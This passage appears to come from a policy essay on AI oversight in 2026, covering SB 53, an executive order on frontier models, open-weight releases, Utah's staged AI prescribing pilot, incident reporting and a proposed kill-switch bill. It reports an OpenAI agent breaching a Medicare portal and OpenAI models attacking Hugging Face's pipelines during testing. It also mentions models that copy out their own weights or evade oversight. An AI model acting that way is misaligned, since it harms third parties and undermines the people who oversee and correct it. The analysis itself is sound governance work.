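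California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes such policies partly enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement covers some of what the European rules miss. But a developer may change its framework, and so lower the standards it must meet, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

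### The American order and the dispute over licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

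Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days later turned the voluntary framework into an implicit threat. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI had at first limited at the government's request.

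People with quite different politics agree with Conner. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and notes that the government justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no reported expert evaluation. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes it as involuntary preapproval in practice. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues instead that the order ruled out an AI equivalent of the agency that approves medicines, but that the hacking benchmark could still be the basis for a mandatory system later.

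The order created no legal duty to obtain approval, but a company that had watched what happened to Anthropic would be unwise to release a powerful model without approval. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Companies may therefore bear most of the burden of licensing without the protections a normal licence provides, which are published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

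The order is also poorly suited to addressing loss of control. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at evading oversight would not count as a covered frontier model.

### Is publishing the weights a separate decision?

A sensible rule would require more evidence of safety before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the model on its own servers. OpenAI followed this principle in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company's researchers then retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same. They found that the copy stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level, and OpenAI published the models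 that August.

Official rules do much less:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding | Lists holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Requires security only for weights that remain unreleased |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; developers' participation is voluntary | No separate rule |
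| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill, not law | A factor for officials to consider when they decide whom the law covers |

The European Code exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is logical, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. As a side effect, however, one company's open release can end another company's commitment to guard its weights. The Code therefore formally accepts that an open release raises the minimum level of ability available to everyone.

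American law makes a stricter rule difficult. Courts are especially suspicious of government attempts to block speech before publication, and generally prefer penalties afterwards. Once model weights are published, a penalty may deter the next developer but cannot recall the copies. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. In a partial precedent from 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was unconstitutional, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

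*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if officials apply them at the right points. The controls' main success so far was against Anthropic's models, which the company could switch off anyway.

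### During use: decisions reserved for people

The case for keeping a decision with people is clearest when a single mistake could be enormous and permanent. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement makes no exception for more capable AI, so better test scores would not be a reason to hand over the decision.

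It is still a fairly weak safeguard. It is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not legally bind either country's later leaders. It also covers only the final decision, not the judgments that lead up to it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. If AI produced the warning, checked it and listed the options, a president with a few minutes to decide would have little basis for disagreeing. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which comes closer to protecting those earlier judgments as well as the final order.

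The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to everyday uses. People who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This stricter rule makes sense because an employer can reconsider a rejected application, but nobody can undo a wrongful imprisonment. These provisions were due to apply from August 2026, although the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027.

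### Utah's pilot: delegation in stages

Most medical decisions lie between these extremes, and Utah is testing how to hand one over to AI gradually, through the kind of limited trial that economists recommend. On October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample.

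The first stage is reversible as long as the physician makes the decision, with enough time and information to catch a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. Someone should also count how many prescriptions the physician rejects, because approving all 100 could mean either that the system is excellent or that the physician has stopped reading them.

In the second stage, patients may start treatment before anyone notices a mistake. The pilot reduces this risk by limiting the AI to a short list of topical treatments, which excludes isotretinoin capsules, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. If a cream irritates someone's skin, they can usually stop using it and recover. For this stage to be reversible, the review has to happen within days, and the clinic has to be able to reach the patient.

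The third stage depends on what the first two could reveal. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, but less than a 1% chance that the first 500 don't. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 reviewed cases includes it. Suppose the system then treats 1,000 people a week and a physician checks 50 of them. The physician would take about 20 weeks on average to check a case with such a mistake, and by then about 20 patients would have been affected.

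A weekly sample may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be a bad way to supervise drugs that can do permanent harm. A state that extends the pilot should therefore base the stages on the worst plausible mistake instead of copying the numbers 100 and 500.

The patient count can also only move the pilot to a later stage, not return it to an earlier one. To make the third stage reversible, the state would need to set in advance an error rate that brings back full approval, and enough physicians would have to be free to do that work. If the company changed its model, the count should start again, because the earlier reviews would be evidence about a different system.

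Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations identify high-stakes settings, including AI research itself, and give each AI system only the permissions its task requires. Organisations can do this without a law specific to medicine. They can also withdraw a permission quickly if they have kept another way of doing the work.

### After harm: reports, orders and emergency plans

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay could have held up efforts to find out what the agent copied, close the gap it used or warn other agencies.

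Reporting rules are meant to prevent such delays:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline once the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | "Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
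| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, concealment, sabotage of a shutdown, or large unintended harm | 15 days |

Irreversibility shortens the deadline only in the first row. It does not explain the order of the other rows, since a death cannot be undone and still has a ten-day deadline. A better explanation is that the deadlines reflect how quickly an incident could spread to other people.

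Stix and colleagues note that SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, but the statute limits this to loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". A breach like the Australian one might therefore not qualify under that heading, even if it had happened in California. All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't apply to an agent whose actions nobody has noticed.

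A government that learns of a danger in time may still need the power to act. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 contains no such power. American export controls worked quickly in June, but Congress did not design them for this purpose.

In July 2026, House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would require kill switches for AI models. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face (Nextgov, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*). A supporter of the bill, quoted by Lieu's office, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

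Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the largest developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model and shut it down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill covers reversibility more carefully than most of the rules in force. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights so that officials could undo a mistaken shutdown. When writing the rules, officials would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and consider moving dependent services to "a backup system or an earlier version".

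The bill has two notable gaps. It covers only companies that offer AI through a hosted service or a similar interface, so it would not cover a company that only published model weights unless officials later widened the definition. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing, so a company could argue that the bill would not cover a repeat of the incident that prompted it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

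The power to give orders is of little use without a plan for carrying them out. Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that cover many scenarios and are easy to carry out. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold calls for governments to have defined response capabilities before the next major incident, along with mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate. A useful plan would name the officials who can order a data centre to disconnect a model, list the hospitals and utilities that rely on it, and include regular drills so that operators don't have to try running a power grid without its AI for the first time during an emergency.

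### Objections to the rules

The usual objection to such measures is that they slow innovation. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow domestic developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. OpenAI cooperated over GPT-5.6 but said it did not want such government access to become "the long-term default". The objection is strongest against a secret process with no deadline, because a company can't plan for it, and weaker against rules that apply only to steps that cannot be undone. A company that has to wait a month before publishing weights can still sell access to the model during that time.

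Enforcement is a more serious problem. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is enough to matter to a large company. Even so, a fine can only give companies a reason to take more care beforehand, because it cannot undo a step already taken.

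Companies also judge themselves. Under the European Code, they define the risk tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are acceptable, and in some circumstances they can skip outside evaluation. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company judging itself can be cautious. The decision would be more reassuring if an outsider could have required it, because next time the company may be further behind its rivals and less willing to hold a system back.

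Finally, no national rule reaches every developer, so a model that is illegal to publish in one country may still be available for download from another. Governments can still prepare for the harm such a model might do, and these preparations help wherever the model came from. For an attack on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation for victims.
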